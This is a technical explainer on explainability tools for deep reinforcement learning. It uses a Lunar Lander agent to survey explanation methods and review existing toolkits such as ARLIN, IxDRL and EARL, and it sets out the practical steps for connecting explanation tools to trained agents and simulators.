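# Explainability toolkits for deep reinforcement learning: what exists and what a comprehensive library would need

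## Trained policies, explanations and toolkits: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, often a simulator. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a reward, which is a number that scores the result. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. Such agents can play Atari games from raw pixels and control robots, but a person who opens the network finds only numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why the agent braked or turned. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply those reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers in the field. A published technique still needs considerable work before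 other people can install it as software and apply it to their own agents.

### What training leaves behind

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation and picks an action. *Part 1* of OpenAI's reinforcement learning tutorial distinguishes the state, which describes the environment completely, from the observation, which may omit some information. Papers often write *s* for both. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each available action. A rollout is a recorded run of the policy, with the observation, action and reward at every step.

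A reward scores one step. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

With γ = 0.99, for instance, 100 points that arrive forty steps from now add about 67 to the present return. Chance can enter through the policy or the environment, so training aims at the expected return, and two functions express it for a policy π:

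$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s, \pi] \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s, a, \pi]$$

The value function V gives the expected return from state *s* if the agent follows π. The Q-function gives the expected return if the agent takes any action *a* in *s* and follows π afterwards. The advantage, Q minus V, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

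Two widely used training algorithms learn different functions. The deep Q-network (DQN) of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) learns Q. The network takes in the state and outputs a predicted return for every action in a single pass, and the agent takes the action with the largest. There is no separate policy to inspect. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns a policy that outputs action probabilities. PPO also learns a value function V, which it uses during training to estimate advantages, but it does not learn a Q-function.

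The difference matters when comparing actions. The differences between a DQN's outputs show how much less reward the agent expects from each alternative. A PPO policy outputs the probability of taking each action, and an action with a probability of 2% may be disastrous or merely second best. One can estimate Q from PPO's value function by trying the action in the simulator and adding the reward to the discounted V of the next state, but the explanation then needs a simulator as well as a network. In either case, the numbers are the agent's own estimates and may be wrong. PPO's policy and value function can share layers or be separate networks. Schulman and colleagues kept them separate in their simulated-robot experiments, while *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes sharing as the usual practice, especially for agents that work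 from images. A hidden layer in a shared network serves both the policy and the value function, so a feature found there may have no bearing on the choice of action.

### The Lunar Lander agent

Lunar Lander is a small simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. It belongs to Gymnasium, an open-source collection of reinforcement-learning environments, whose *Lunar Lander* page describes the rules. The agent observes eight numbers and has four actions: do nothing, fire the left orientation engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right orientation engine. At every step, the reward is higher the closer the craft is to the pad and the slower it moves, and lower the more it tilts. Each leg touching the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of firing subtracts 0.03 points for a side engine and 0.3 for the main engine. A safe landing adds 100 points, a crash subtracts 100, and a run that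 totals at least 200 counts as a solution.

Suppose a trained agent, late in its descent, receives the numbers in the middle column below. The values are invented but lie within the simulator's allowed ranges.

| Feature | Number the network receives | In consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.10 | 1.0 unit to the right of the pad's centre |
| Height | 0.60 | 4.0 units above the pad |
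| Horizontal velocity | −0.10 | 0.5 units per second, towards the pad |
| Vertical velocity | −0.80 | 6.0 units per second, downwards |
| Angle | 0.30 | 0.30 radians, about 17 degrees |
| Angular velocity | 0.10 | 0.25 radians per second, tilt increasing |
| Left leg touching the ground | 0 | no |
| Right leg touching the ground | 0 | no |

The craft leans to one side and is falling fast enough to cover the remaining height in about two-thirds of a second at constant speed. The agent fires the main engine.

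The two columns of numbers differ because the simulator scales its features unevenly, which Gymnasium lists among the environment's known bugs. The uneven scaling is also a problem for explanation tools that change every input by the same amount. Changing each input by 0.1 changes the spacecraft's vertical velocity by 0.75 units per second but its horizontal velocity by only 0.5.

### What one can ask about it

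Someone watching this descent could want to know quite different things:

- Which of the eight inputs mattered? The falling speed may have settled the choice while the horizontal position hardly counted.
- Why the main engine, and not an orientation engine that could have corrected the tilt at a tenth of the penalty per frame?
- Where does the agent fail? Each descent begins with a random push to the craft, and over a thousand descents some pushes may lead to crashes. In some states the policy may also be close to indifferent between two actions.
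- What rule does the agent follow? It might amount to something like "below a certain height and above a certain speed, fire the main engine".
- What does the network compute on the way to its output? A group of hidden units might, for example, track the time left before impact.

An answer to one of these questions rarely answers another. A score for each input does not show what would have happened under a different action, and a list of crashes does not provide a rule. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, ask for clarity about which questions an explanation technique can address, because a user may otherwise mistake a correlation for a cause.

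A question about which inputs matter can concern an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, or predictions of those outcomes. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a self-driving car that follows road signs. At a junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but the road to the left is exactly as long, so the sign explains the turn but has no influence on the distance travelled. The signs also show distances, which the car ignores but an observer could use to predict how far it still has to go. Similarly, the lander's tilt might decide which engine fires in a state where either choice leads to the same safe landing. Beechey and colleagues contend that earlier work using Shapley values (a way of dividing credit among inputs, borrowed from game theory) often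 left unclear which of the three it was explaining, and never explained outcomes. They make this criticism in support of their own framework, but the distinction does not depend on it.

### Local and global, post-hoc and by design

A local explanation concerns one decision, such as the engine burn above, while a global explanation concerns the policy's behaviour as a whole. According to Puiutta and Veith's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a local explanation can lead a user to trust a particular prediction, and a global one can lead them to trust the model. Some authors define global explanations more broadly. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) also includes explanations of the agent's learning scheme and its decision problem.

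Many techniques can give both global and local explanations. In a decision tree that imitates the lander's policy, for example, the whole tree is a global explanation, and the path through its branches for the tilted, falling craft is a local one. Puiutta and Veith list one such tree method under both headings.

The other distinction concerns timing. A policy is interpretable by design (also called "intrinsically" interpretable) if its form is readable from the start, as with a small decision tree or a short set of rules. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and leaves the policy unchanged. Anyone who has a trained network and does not want to train another can use only post-hoc methods. These methods preserve the agent's skill, but the explanation is separate from the policy and may not match it. Milani and colleagues point out that a surrogate model, a readable model trained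 to imitate a policy, explains the approximation and not the original network, however well the surrogate performs.

How much the approximation loses depends on how readable it has to be. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a tree that Coppens and colleagues trained to imitate an agent in a version of the game *Mario*. The tree did not match the agent's performance. Deeper trees earned more reward, but their longer decision paths are harder for a person to follow.

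### Why a classifier's explanation is not enough

Researchers developed most explanation techniques in machine learning for classifiers, which are models that assign a label to an input. A policy superficially resembles a classifier. OpenAI's tutorial makes this comparison for policies with a fixed set of actions, where the network takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action, just as an image classifier outputs a probability for each label. Researchers have therefore applied classifier tools to agents with little change. These tools include LIME and SHAP, which are general-purpose techniques for scoring input features, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output.

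These tools work on a single decision, but an agent's later inputs depend partly on its earlier actions. When the tilted lander fires its main engine, the thrust pushes it sideways as well as up, changing its speed and position in the next frame. A classifier that mislabels one photograph has no such effect on the next. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) treats this temporal dependency as the reason explaining an agent differs from interpreting a classifier, and as an opportunity, since a sequence of transitions can show how an action served a long-term goal.

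The reason for an action can lie well before or after the action itself. Firing the main engine for thirty frames loses the lander 9 points, and crashing loses it 100. A feature score can show that vertical velocity weighed heavily in the choice, but not that the burn was worth the lost points because the craft would otherwise have hit the ground. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the same gap with an agent in a grid of squares that must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. The agent might move right because of a blue key it collected some time ago, or because of a blue lock several moves away. Highlighting parts of the current square's surroundings captures neither reason very well. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) sorts explanations by time horizon and uses "proactive" for those that deal with longer-term consequences.

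This argument has limits. A policy without memory computes its action only from the current observation, so if the blue key matters, some input must record that the agent is carrying it. Future outcomes are not inputs either. They shaped the network's weights during training, when actions that led to high returns became more likely. A good feature attribution may therefore accurately explain how the network chose "main engine" without explaining why training favoured that action. This omission matters little to an engineer who suspects that the agent is ignoring a sensor, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know what would have happened if the engine had not fired.

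Gajcin and Dusparic also point to a more practical obstacle. LIME and many methods for generating counterfactuals (similar inputs that would have produced a different output) rely on the classifier's training data, and reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent. For the lander, somebody has to collect rollouts to use instead. Rollouts from a competent agent contain few steep, fast, badly tilted descents, so there will be the least data on the situations people most want explained.

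### Methods, toolkits, benchmarks and libraries

A method is a technique for producing one kind of explanation. For example, one method blurs patches of a game screen and measures how much the policy's output changes. Another ranks states by the gap between their best and worst Q-values to find where a wrong choice would reduce the expected return most. A toolkit is installable software that packages one or more methods so that people other than their authors can use them. By this definition, code released with a paper is not a toolkit if it runs only on the paper's agent and game, even if it implements a method faithfully.

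A benchmark fixes a set of tasks, agents and measures so that researchers can compare explanation methods. Milani and colleagues list developing such standardised comparisons as work for the field. A benchmark produces a score for an explanation method. The score could help the owner of a lander agent decide which method to rely on, but it would not be an explanation of why that agent fired its engine.

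A comprehensive library is a toolkit that covers several kinds of explanation, agents and environments through one interface. Gymnasium already provides a common interface for running environments. Its page *An API standard for reinforcement learning* shows a short loop of code that resets an environment, takes an action and receives the next observation and reward, with a comment marking where the user inserts a policy. The name Lunar Lander appears in only one line, and the same calls work for the other environments in the collection. A comprehensive explanation library would offer a similar interface for explaining policies. A user would connect the lander's policy once and could then request feature scores, a comparison with the orientation engines, a set of likely failures, a readable rule or a look inside the network.

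A package can have many methods and still not meet this definition. Ten algorithms for scoring input features all address the same question about the lander and leave the others unanswered. Coverage of agents is a separate requirement. A package that relies on Q-values from a DQN may have a method for every question but be of no use for a lander trained with PPO.

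## Why practitioners lack a general toolkit

A researcher who wants to explain the lander's policy can choose among many published methods and a few packages, but there seems to be no comprehensive library. Searches of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards, and of the web in late 2026, found none. One may still exist inside a company or in a repository that no paper describes.

Existing packages are narrower than a general toolkit. MITRE, an American research organisation, publishes ARLIN, which visualises how a trained agent decides and looks for points where it could fail. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) presents a toolkit for assessing an agent's competence. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) introduces EARL, a Python library for counterfactual explanations only. According to that paper, earlier code for such explanations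 typically supports a single method or runs only in benchmark environments. Mishra, Phung and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *SafeRL-Lite* that reinforcement-learning toolkits often have no built-in way to give readable reasons for a decision. Their own library works with deep Q-learning, so it does not help with agents trained using PPO.

Both papers announce new software, so their authors had a motive to stress what other software lacks. The literature surveys are a better check.

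### What the research has produced

Saulières built his collection of papers from 12 earlier surveys, the papers they led him to and keyword searches, with 2024 as the cutoff year. He places 238 of the papers squarely within explainable reinforcement learning. Only 55 of these (23%) compare their explanations with those of another method in the field, and 55, not necessarily the same ones, include a user study. Someone choosing methods for a library would therefore find no such comparison in about three-quarters of the papers.

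He also counts 176 works that explain the policy as a whole, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of interactions between agent and environment. (These sum to 279, so the counts must overlap or include neighbouring work.) The figure of 176 overstates what is available to someone who already has a trained network, because it includes 54 works that learn a readable policy from the start, which are useful only to someone willing to train again. Another 34 fit a surrogate model.

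Similarly, only some of the 90 works on single actions would suit the lander. Most of those that explain an action by its input features produce saliency maps, which need an agent that sees images, unlike the lander. Just 31 explain an action by what the agent expects to follow from it, such as the states it expects to reach or the kinds of reward it is pursuing. Saulières suspects that so few works deal with sequences because of earlier research on classifiers, where methods explain either one decision or the whole model. His figures count papers and don't directly show whether their code installs or runs.

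From these gaps he derives four needs: comparisons between methods, shared metrics, user studies and user interfaces. He doesn't list a toolkit as a separate need, but he notes under user interfaces that *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) proposed building a toolbox.

Vouros does propose a general toolbox, and it is the first of his challenges for the field. He wants tools "as general as possible" that present explanations in several forms, such as text and images, and let users explore them at different levels of detail. He objects that existing proposals for presenting explanations are fragmentary and ad hoc, with mixed results or no evidence that they work in real settings. However, Vouros uses "explanation" for what a user sees and "interpretation" for the content behind it. His toolbox is thus largely a presentation layer, although he also expects it to filter and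 transform the content, and Saulières reasonably classifies it as an interface. Vouros's next challenge is closer to a comprehensive library, since it calls for approaches that handle the overall policy, specific responses and feature importance jointly.

*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) also mentions the toolbox, but only when summarising Vouros. The summary merges three of his challenges, so that the toolbox itself is supposed to be comprehensive and transparent. The review's own suggestions for future work include harder tasks, more medical applications and tests on the people who will receive the explanations, but not software. Support in the surveys for a general toolkit therefore comes mostly from one author's proposal, which was for something somewhat different.

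### How the surveys sort the methods

A person looking for a suitable method would naturally start from a survey's categories, but these vary a good deal. Puiutta and Veith's 2020 survey, which *Explainability in reinforcement learning* calls the first in the field, borrowed its categories from work on classifiers. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet et al., 2020) did the same, dividing the literature into transparent algorithms and post-hoc explanations. Milani and colleagues chose categories closer to reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing et al., 2022) groups methods by the part of the problem they explain. Vouros writes for human operators, who must decide when to trust an agent and when to take over from it. Hickling and colleagues sort 59 papers by application. Saulières, finding no consensus, added a scheme based on what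 a method explains and how.

The table shows where one method, a saliency map for an agent that plays Atari games, belongs under each scheme's definitions.

| Survey | Categories | Place of the saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | Local or global; intrinsic or post-hoc | Local, post-hoc |
| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance; learning process and decision problem; policy level | Feature importance |
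| Qing and colleagues | Agent model; reward; state; task | State |
| Vouros | Overall policy and objectives; responses in specific states; inspection of one internal model | Responses in specific states |
| Hickling and colleagues | Video games; vehicle guidance; system control; robotic manipulators; networks; medicine | Video games |
| Saulières | Policy, sequence or action; then the means of explaining it | Action, by feature importance |

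Except for the scheme based on applications, these placements are compatible, because they all describe a method that scores the parts of one input for one decision. A decision tree that imitates the policy is harder to place. Puiutta and Veith count it as both local and global. Saulières acknowledges that surrogate trees also explain individual choices, but puts them at the policy level because their main product is a readable policy.

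Sorting by application also makes it harder to assess a single technique. A reader of Hickling and colleagues who wants to know how SHAP performs has to read separate chapters on vehicles, control systems and robot arms, though the technique is the same in each.

A reading list does not solve the problem either. Context Awesome's *awesome-explainable-reinforcement-learning*, a third-party index of the GitHub list that accompanies the survey by Qing and colleagues, has 124 entries. These point to separate works, so a user who chooses three of them still has to get three sets of code running.

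### What ten practitioners wanted

Surveys of papers cannot show what people lack when they work with agents. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten practitioners (four women and six men, average age 31) who frequently used explanation methods. They worked on recommender systems, game AI, reinforcement-learning research, an intelligent wind farm and autonomous driving. The half-hour video interviews covered why participants used explanation methods, which ones they used, what they thought of them and how they would improve them. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, then reconciled their findings.

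The practitioners mainly wanted to catch abnormal decisions, find an algorithm's limitations so they could improve it, and help end users trust the agent to the right degree. Explanations had sometimes helped. One participant's self-driving car kept colliding with other cars in roundabouts, and the explanations indicated that the agent mistook a roundabout for an intersection and could not find the traffic lights. The team added a module for roundabouts. Another participant saw from a saliency map that a StarCraft II agent was attending to useless background. The participant suspected a misleading reward setting and changed the algorithm, which then worked.

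Most of what they reported about existing methods was less happy, and Wu and colleagues group the complaints into four pitfalls:

- *Simplism*: the explanation leaves out the reasoning. One participant's tool merely repeated what the agent had done in the last few steps. Another had distilled a game policy into a decision tree, which gave obvious reasons for simple moves and plainly wrong ones for sophisticated moves.
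- *Parochialism*: the method works in some situations and fails in others. One participant's tool coped with the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* but not with all games. Wu and colleagues traced this to an assumption that every state feature can be reduced to yes or no.
- *Subjectivism*: the explanation credits the agent with reasoning it may not be capable of. One tool attributed a car's acceleration to a prediction about the next traffic light, while the developer thought the car was probably just on a downhill road. The tool had learned from explanations that human observers wrote.
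- *Formalism*: the output takes too much effort to understand. One participant had to explain how saliency maps worked every time end users saw one.

They also complained that researchers had concentrated on algorithms and neglected interfaces that show which explanation belongs to which decision.

None of the ten interviewees is quoted asking for a general toolkit, so the case for one has to be inferred from their complaints, and only some of those support it. The developer whose decision tree gave wrong reasons could have tried a feature attribution on the same decision if a library had offered it through a single function call. But a larger choice of methods would not have fixed the tool that learned to imitate human explanations, because the tool itself was unreliable. Wu and colleagues also recruited people who already used explanation methods often, so the interviews include nothing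 from developers who gave up because they could not get a method to run.

### Whether supervised-learning libraries are enough

Supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, already has several general explanation libraries. SHAP works on almost any model it can call as a function. Captum, developed at Meta, works on PyTorch networks and can attribute an output to hidden units as well as inputs. IBM's AIX360 combines several kinds of explanation, including readable rules and contrastive explanations, which are close to counterfactuals. Microsoft's InterpretML offers readable models and methods for explaining opaque ones. A policy network is also a function, so these libraries ought to work on it, and one could object that practitioners already have a general toolkit.

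Practitioners can, to a considerable extent, use general explainers such as SHAP and LIME on reinforcement learning agents. To use SHAP on an agent that controls a lander, a practitioner writes a short function that takes the eight observations and returns the probability of firing the main engine, and supplies some recorded observations for comparison. Researchers have often used such explainers this way. Hickling and colleagues review seven papers on system control, of which four use SHAP and one uses LIME, and six on robotic manipulators, of which three use SHAP. In one traffic-signal study, SHAP values showed that the agent gave little weight to sensors facing directions with light traffic, as an engineer would hope.

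The libraries can do more than score features. Recorded observations paired with the agent's actions form a labelled data set, so InterpretML can fit a readable model to them. If the policy runs in PyTorch, Captum can examine its hidden layers. With these methods, a determined user could partly answer three of the lander questions: which inputs mattered, what rule the agent follows and what the network computes internally.

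To answer the other two questions, the software has to run the simulator, and a library designed around a model and a data set has no way to do that. One question is why the agent chose the main engine and not an orientation engine. A contrastive method for classifiers can find a slightly different observation at which the network would switch engines, but it cannot check whether the craft could ever reach that state or what would happen after the switch. The other question is where the agent fails. Answering it requires running many descents and looking for crashes or near misses.

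The reviewed studies also found problems with feature scoring, where the general libraries are strongest. In a ship-docking experiment by Løver and colleagues, LIME and SHAP were too slow for real-time explanations, and surrogate trees did better. Remman and colleagues used SHAP on a robot arm that moves a lever. The arm's joint variables did not feature in the scores as they had expected, and they suspected that dependence between states was the cause. They later altered SHAP to capture indirect effects, because the standard version they started from measures only each feature's direct effect.

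The objection is right about feature attribution, and a new library would do better to call SHAP or Captum than to rewrite them. But it is wrong about explanations that depend on what happens next. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* gives related reasons why explanation research has concentrated on supervised learning. Rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them, it is hard to tell which action deserves the credit, and the data are not independent samples, since successive frames of one descent are nearly identical.

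### Why nobody has built one

The evidence on causes is uneven. The best-documented cause is that explanation code depends on the environment. Gajcin and colleagues demonstrate their library, EARL, on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme in which an agent moves bikes between five stations. They first had to modify the simulator so that it prepared observations in the same way during training and explanation. They also had to convert the agent's actions into EARL's required format, with a source station, a target station and a number of bikes, and add a function that puts the simulation into an arbitrary intermediate state, so that EARL could try different actions from the same point. Outside users can expect to do similar work for each new environment, since EARL's own developers had to do it for their demonstration.

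Some explanation methods also depend on the type of agent. A method that ranks states by their Q-values works directly on a DQN agent but not on a PPO agent, which doesn't output Q-values. Other methods depend on the network's architecture. Vouros describes a saliency technique that Huber and colleagues adapted to the layers of one DQN variant. These differences between agents are well documented, but their role in preventing a general library is an inference, and they seem to make one harder to build rather than impossible. EARL, for example, includes wrappers that give different agents a common set of functions, along with basic versions of both DQN and PPO.

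The shortage of shared metrics and comparisons is equally well documented. Saulières reports that the field has no unified way of comparing methods, and Vouros calls for common experimental protocols and comparative evaluations. Neither connects this shortage to the missing toolkit, but the connection is plausible, since a team that cannot tell which of several attribution methods is most accurate has little basis for deciding which to maintain. Work on shared evaluation has begun with XRL-Bench, a benchmark for methods that score input features.

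Disagreement over categories is probably a minor cause. Saulières shows that the disagreement is real, but researchers on classifiers have never settled their vocabulary either. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* notes that many papers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably while others insist on a distinction. Developers built SHAP and Captum despite this. A library's functions need agreed inputs and outputs, but developers can group the functions under any headings they like.

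The remaining possible explanation is academic incentives. Researchers can publish a new method, but they generally can't publish the work of keeping old code compatible with new versions of Gymnasium and PyTorch. This would explain why the field has hundreds of papers and few maintained packages, and many researchers would find it familiar. However, it is an inference, and neither the surveys nor the ten interviews provide direct evidence for it. One could test it by checking how much of the code released with the papers in Saulières's collection still runs.

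## Connecting an explanation tool to a trained agent

Without a general toolkit, the owner of the lander agent has to connect each explanation tool separately. How much work this takes depends on what the tool needs access to. Some methods need only a file of past descents, while others need the network's internals or a simulator that can return the spacecraft to a point partway through a descent.

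### Five levels of access

- *Logged observations and actions.* The tool works from recorded rollouts and never touches the agent. It can count crashes or fit a decision tree to the agent's choices, but it cannot find out what the agent would do in a situation missing from the log.
- *Policy queries.* The tool submits an observation, real or invented, and gets back an action or a probability for each action. It could reduce the lander's tilt from 0.30 to 0.10 and check whether the agent still fires the main engine.
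- *Values.* The tool also reads the agent's V or Q estimates.
- *Gradients and activations.* A gradient measures how quickly an output changes with an input, and an activation is the output of a hidden unit. Both require the network itself and not just its final outputs.
- *State restoration.* The tool puts the simulator into an earlier or hypothetical state and runs it from there.

Restoring an earlier state depends on the simulator, while the other kinds of access depend on the agent, so a user can have either without the other. A company might let customers query a policy without releasing its weights, even though the simulator is open source. A laboratory with a real robot arm may have full access to the network but cannot put a dropped object back in mid-air.

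| Family of methods | Logs | Policy queries | V or Q | Gradients or activations | State restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring inputs by changing them | for typical values | yes | – | – | – |
| Scoring inputs by gradients | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Generating counterfactual states from data | yes | to check the results | – | – | – |
| Searching the simulator for counterfactual states | – | yes | – | – | yes |
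| Comparing the returns of two actions | – | if there is no Q | Q is enough alone | – | if there is no Q |
| Finding weak or uncertain states | yes | yes | for some measures | for some groupings | – |
| Fitting a readable surrogate | yes | to label extra states | – | – | – |
| Studying hidden units | yes | – | – | yes | – |

### What the training libraries expose

Gymnasium provides the simulator, and its *Env* page documents the functions for resetting, stepping, drawing and closing an environment. The page also covers the random-number generator and the `unwrapped` property, which returns the bare simulation beneath any layers of added code. It lists no function for saving or restoring a state. The release notes for version 1.0 (October 2024) describe a proposed alternative interface, FuncEnv, which holds the simulator's full state in a single object and computes the next state from any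 state and action. With FuncEnv, a tool could restore a state just by keeping that object. However, the Lunar Lander page documents only the standard interface.

Stable-Baselines3, a library of training algorithms built on PyTorch, gives access to everything on the agent's side. In its *Examples*, one call reloads a saved Lunar Lander agent and another, `predict`, returns the agent's action. The policy object inside the model provides action probabilities and state values (V). For agents such as PPO, *classes stable baseline3 diagram* (2023), an unofficial chart of the code, lists `get_distribution` for the probabilities and `predict_values` for the values.

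*Source code for sb3_contrib.common.maskable.policies*, from the extension package SB3-Contrib, shows the order of operations for one such policy. The code prepares the observation, extracts features, computes separate hidden features for the policy and the value function, and returns an action, a value and a log probability. Because the weights are ordinary PyTorch tensors, a library such as Captum can compute gradients through them. Some of those weights don't affect the action, and one of the Stable-Baselines3 examples keeps only those with "policy", "action" or "shared_net" in their names.

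A saved model contains no rollouts and, by default, no replay buffer, the store of past transitions from which algorithms such as DQN learn. The buffer would be a poor substitute for rollouts because many of its actions come from earlier, less skilled versions of the policy.

Sequeira and Gervasio wrote in 2023 that IxDRL natively supports RLlib, a library that distributes training over many machines. Code that depends on another library's internals can break with any new release of that library, so someone with a recent RLlib agent should first confirm that IxDRL can still extract the action probabilities and values.

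### Recording the lander's descents

Most tools need rollouts, which a short program can record. The pseudocode below extends Gymnasium's standard loop for an agent that has no memory.

```
env = make("LunarLander-v3")
policy = load_agent()
normalise = load_frozen_statistics()   # does nothing if training used none

for run in 0 to 999:
    seed = 10000 + run
    raw = env.reset(seed)
    repeat for step = 0, 1, 2, ...:
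        obs    = normalise(raw)
        probs  = policy.probabilities(obs)
        value  = policy.value(obs)
        action = index of the largest entry in probs
        next_raw, reward, terminated, truncated = env.step(action)
        save(run, seed, step, raw, obs, probs, value,
             action, reward, terminated, truncated)
        raw = next_raw
        if terminated or truncated:
            save_final_observation(run, raw)
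            stop this run
```

Each recorded descent has its own seed. For ordinary use, Gymnasium recommends seeding only once, right after creating the environment. The random number generator then carries on from one episode to the next, which gives the agent varied starts. With a single seed for the whole recording, replaying descent 731 would require first replaying the 730 before it.

The program saves the raw observation for people to read and the normalised one for the network. It also distinguishes a descent that ended (`terminated`) from one that a time limit cut short (`truncated`), because a lander that ran out of time still has reward to come, unlike one that crashed. Stable-Baselines3's example loops for parallel environments use a single `dones` value that merges the two cases.

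The file needs to record some information only once: the library versions, the discount factor, the preprocessing steps in order, and whether the agent chose its most probable action or sampled. One of IxDRL's measures combines a reward with the discount factor and the values of two successive states, so a user cannot compute it if the time steps are shuffled or the discount factor is missing.

Storage is trivial for the lander. Eight numbers at four bytes each take 32 bytes, or 32 MB per million steps. Image agents are another matter. A typical Atari agent receives four stacked greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, at one byte per pixel:

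$$84 \times 84 \times 4 = 28{,}224 \text{ bytes per step} \approx 28 \text{ GB per million steps}$$

Saving the pixels as 32-bit numbers raises this to about 113 GB. Saving each frame once and rebuilding the stacks later reduces it to about 7 GB, as long as the rebuilding code never mixes frames from two games. Activations take less space, at about 2 GB per million steps for a layer of 512 units.

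### How ARLIN, IxDRL and EARL collect their data

ARLIN, described in *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, 2023), uses separate components to load a model and to measure it. A loader returns a trained model that can run in its environment. A datapoint class defines which internal quantities to keep at each step, and a collector fetches them from the network. The XRLDataset stores these quantities alongside the observation, action, reward, step number and end-of-episode flag.

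MITRE's *Explainability Tutorial* happens to use the lander. Its script downloads a PPO agent trained with Stable-Baselines3, creates a ready-made collector for that kind of agent and fills a data set with 50,000 datapoints. ARLIN's analyses, which group similar states and look for likely failures, then work mainly from the data set. (For an Atari agent, the same number of stacked observations would take 1.4 GB.)

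A user with a custom network has more work to do. Any function that returns a working model can be the loader, but the datapoint and collector classes must inherit from ARLIN's base classes, and whoever writes the collector has to know where in the architecture to find each quantity.

The tutorial also uses version 2 of Lunar Lander, while Gymnasium now documents version 3. The task is the same, but version 3 declares wider ranges for some observations, such as ±10 instead of ±5 for the velocities. A tool that perturbs observations in proportion to their declared ranges would alter the falling speed twice as much in version 3, so its scores could differ even if the policy stayed the same.

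IxDRL organises its data by what the training algorithm learned. Sequeira and Gervasio distinguish four families of agent:

- policy-gradient agents, such as PPO, supply a probability distribution over actions;
- value-based agents, such as DQN, supply V or Q;
- model-based agents supply a prediction of the next observation and reward;
- distributional agents supply a distribution of possible returns instead of one average.

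IxDRL records whichever of these the agent has at every step, together with the observation, action and reward. An agent usually supplies only some of them, so IxDRL runs only some of its analyses. For example, it can't measure the environment's randomness for a lander trained with PPO, because that measure needs a distributional agent.

This design works with many agents, but a measure's meaning can change from one agent to another without the user noticing. IxDRL ideally measures risk as the gap between the best and worst Q-values. Sequeira and Gervasio's agents had no Q-function, so they used the gap between the two largest action probabilities. These measures can disagree. For example, a PPO policy that gives two engines nearly equal probability gets a low risk score even if cutting all engines would be fatal. Anyone comparing the "riskiness" of a DQN lander and a PPO lander should check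 which formula produced each number.

EARL keeps its tool connected to the agent throughout. Its model wrappers give every agent the same functions, which EARL's counterfactual methods call to get the chosen action and related measures. A new type of agent needs a new wrapper but no change to the explanation code. Gajcin and colleagues explain that if the user supplies no trained model, the wrapper automatically trains a new one with standard settings. This is convenient for a first trial, but if a user's own model fails to reach the wrapper, the user could get explanations of a different agent.

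### Changing the simulator

The wrappers connect the agent to the tool. Gajcin and colleagues describe three changes for their bike-sharing demonstration, all to the simulator.

A single method, `generate_obs`, builds the agent's observation from features of the stations, the pending decision and the system as a whole. The simulator calls it after every step and reset, during both training and explanation. If two pieces of code assembled the 38 features separately, their order or scaling could easily differ.

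They then defined an action as three whole numbers (source, target, bikes). With five stations and ten options for the number of bikes, this gives 250 combinations, of which 50 move bikes from a station to itself. The numbers start at zero, so the simulator also needs a rule for whether the tenth option means nine bikes or ten.

The third change was a method called `set_nonstoch_state`, which restores an intermediate state. An ordinary reset only returns to the beginning of an episode.

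The tool can recover an earlier state of the lander without a new method, by resetting the simulator with the recorded seed and repeating the logged actions up to the moment of interest. This works only if the same seed and actions always produce the same descent. According to the Gymnasium release notes, version 2 of Lunar Lander did not fully destroy its physics world on reset, so in some cases a replay could differ from the original descent. Version 3 fixed this.

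A hypothetical state, such as the same fall with the craft upright, is harder to set up because there may be no sequence of actions that leads to it. Someone has to write a function that undoes the uneven scaling of the eight features and sets the craft's position and speed in the physics engine. The function cannot switch on a leg-contact flag directly, because contact depends on where the legs are. The eight features also leave out the shape of the ground and, if the user has turned on wind, the random offset that determines the wind's pattern.

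Wrappers can hold state too. Gymnasium puts three wrappers around the lander environment, and one of them enforces the time limit. If a tool restores the lander's state but not that wrapper's step count, the new run may stop too early or too late.

### Errors that still produce an explanation

Mistakes in connecting the tool to the agent often produce no error message. The lander's network accepts any eight numbers and returns four probabilities, and the tool then explains that output whether or not it is correct.

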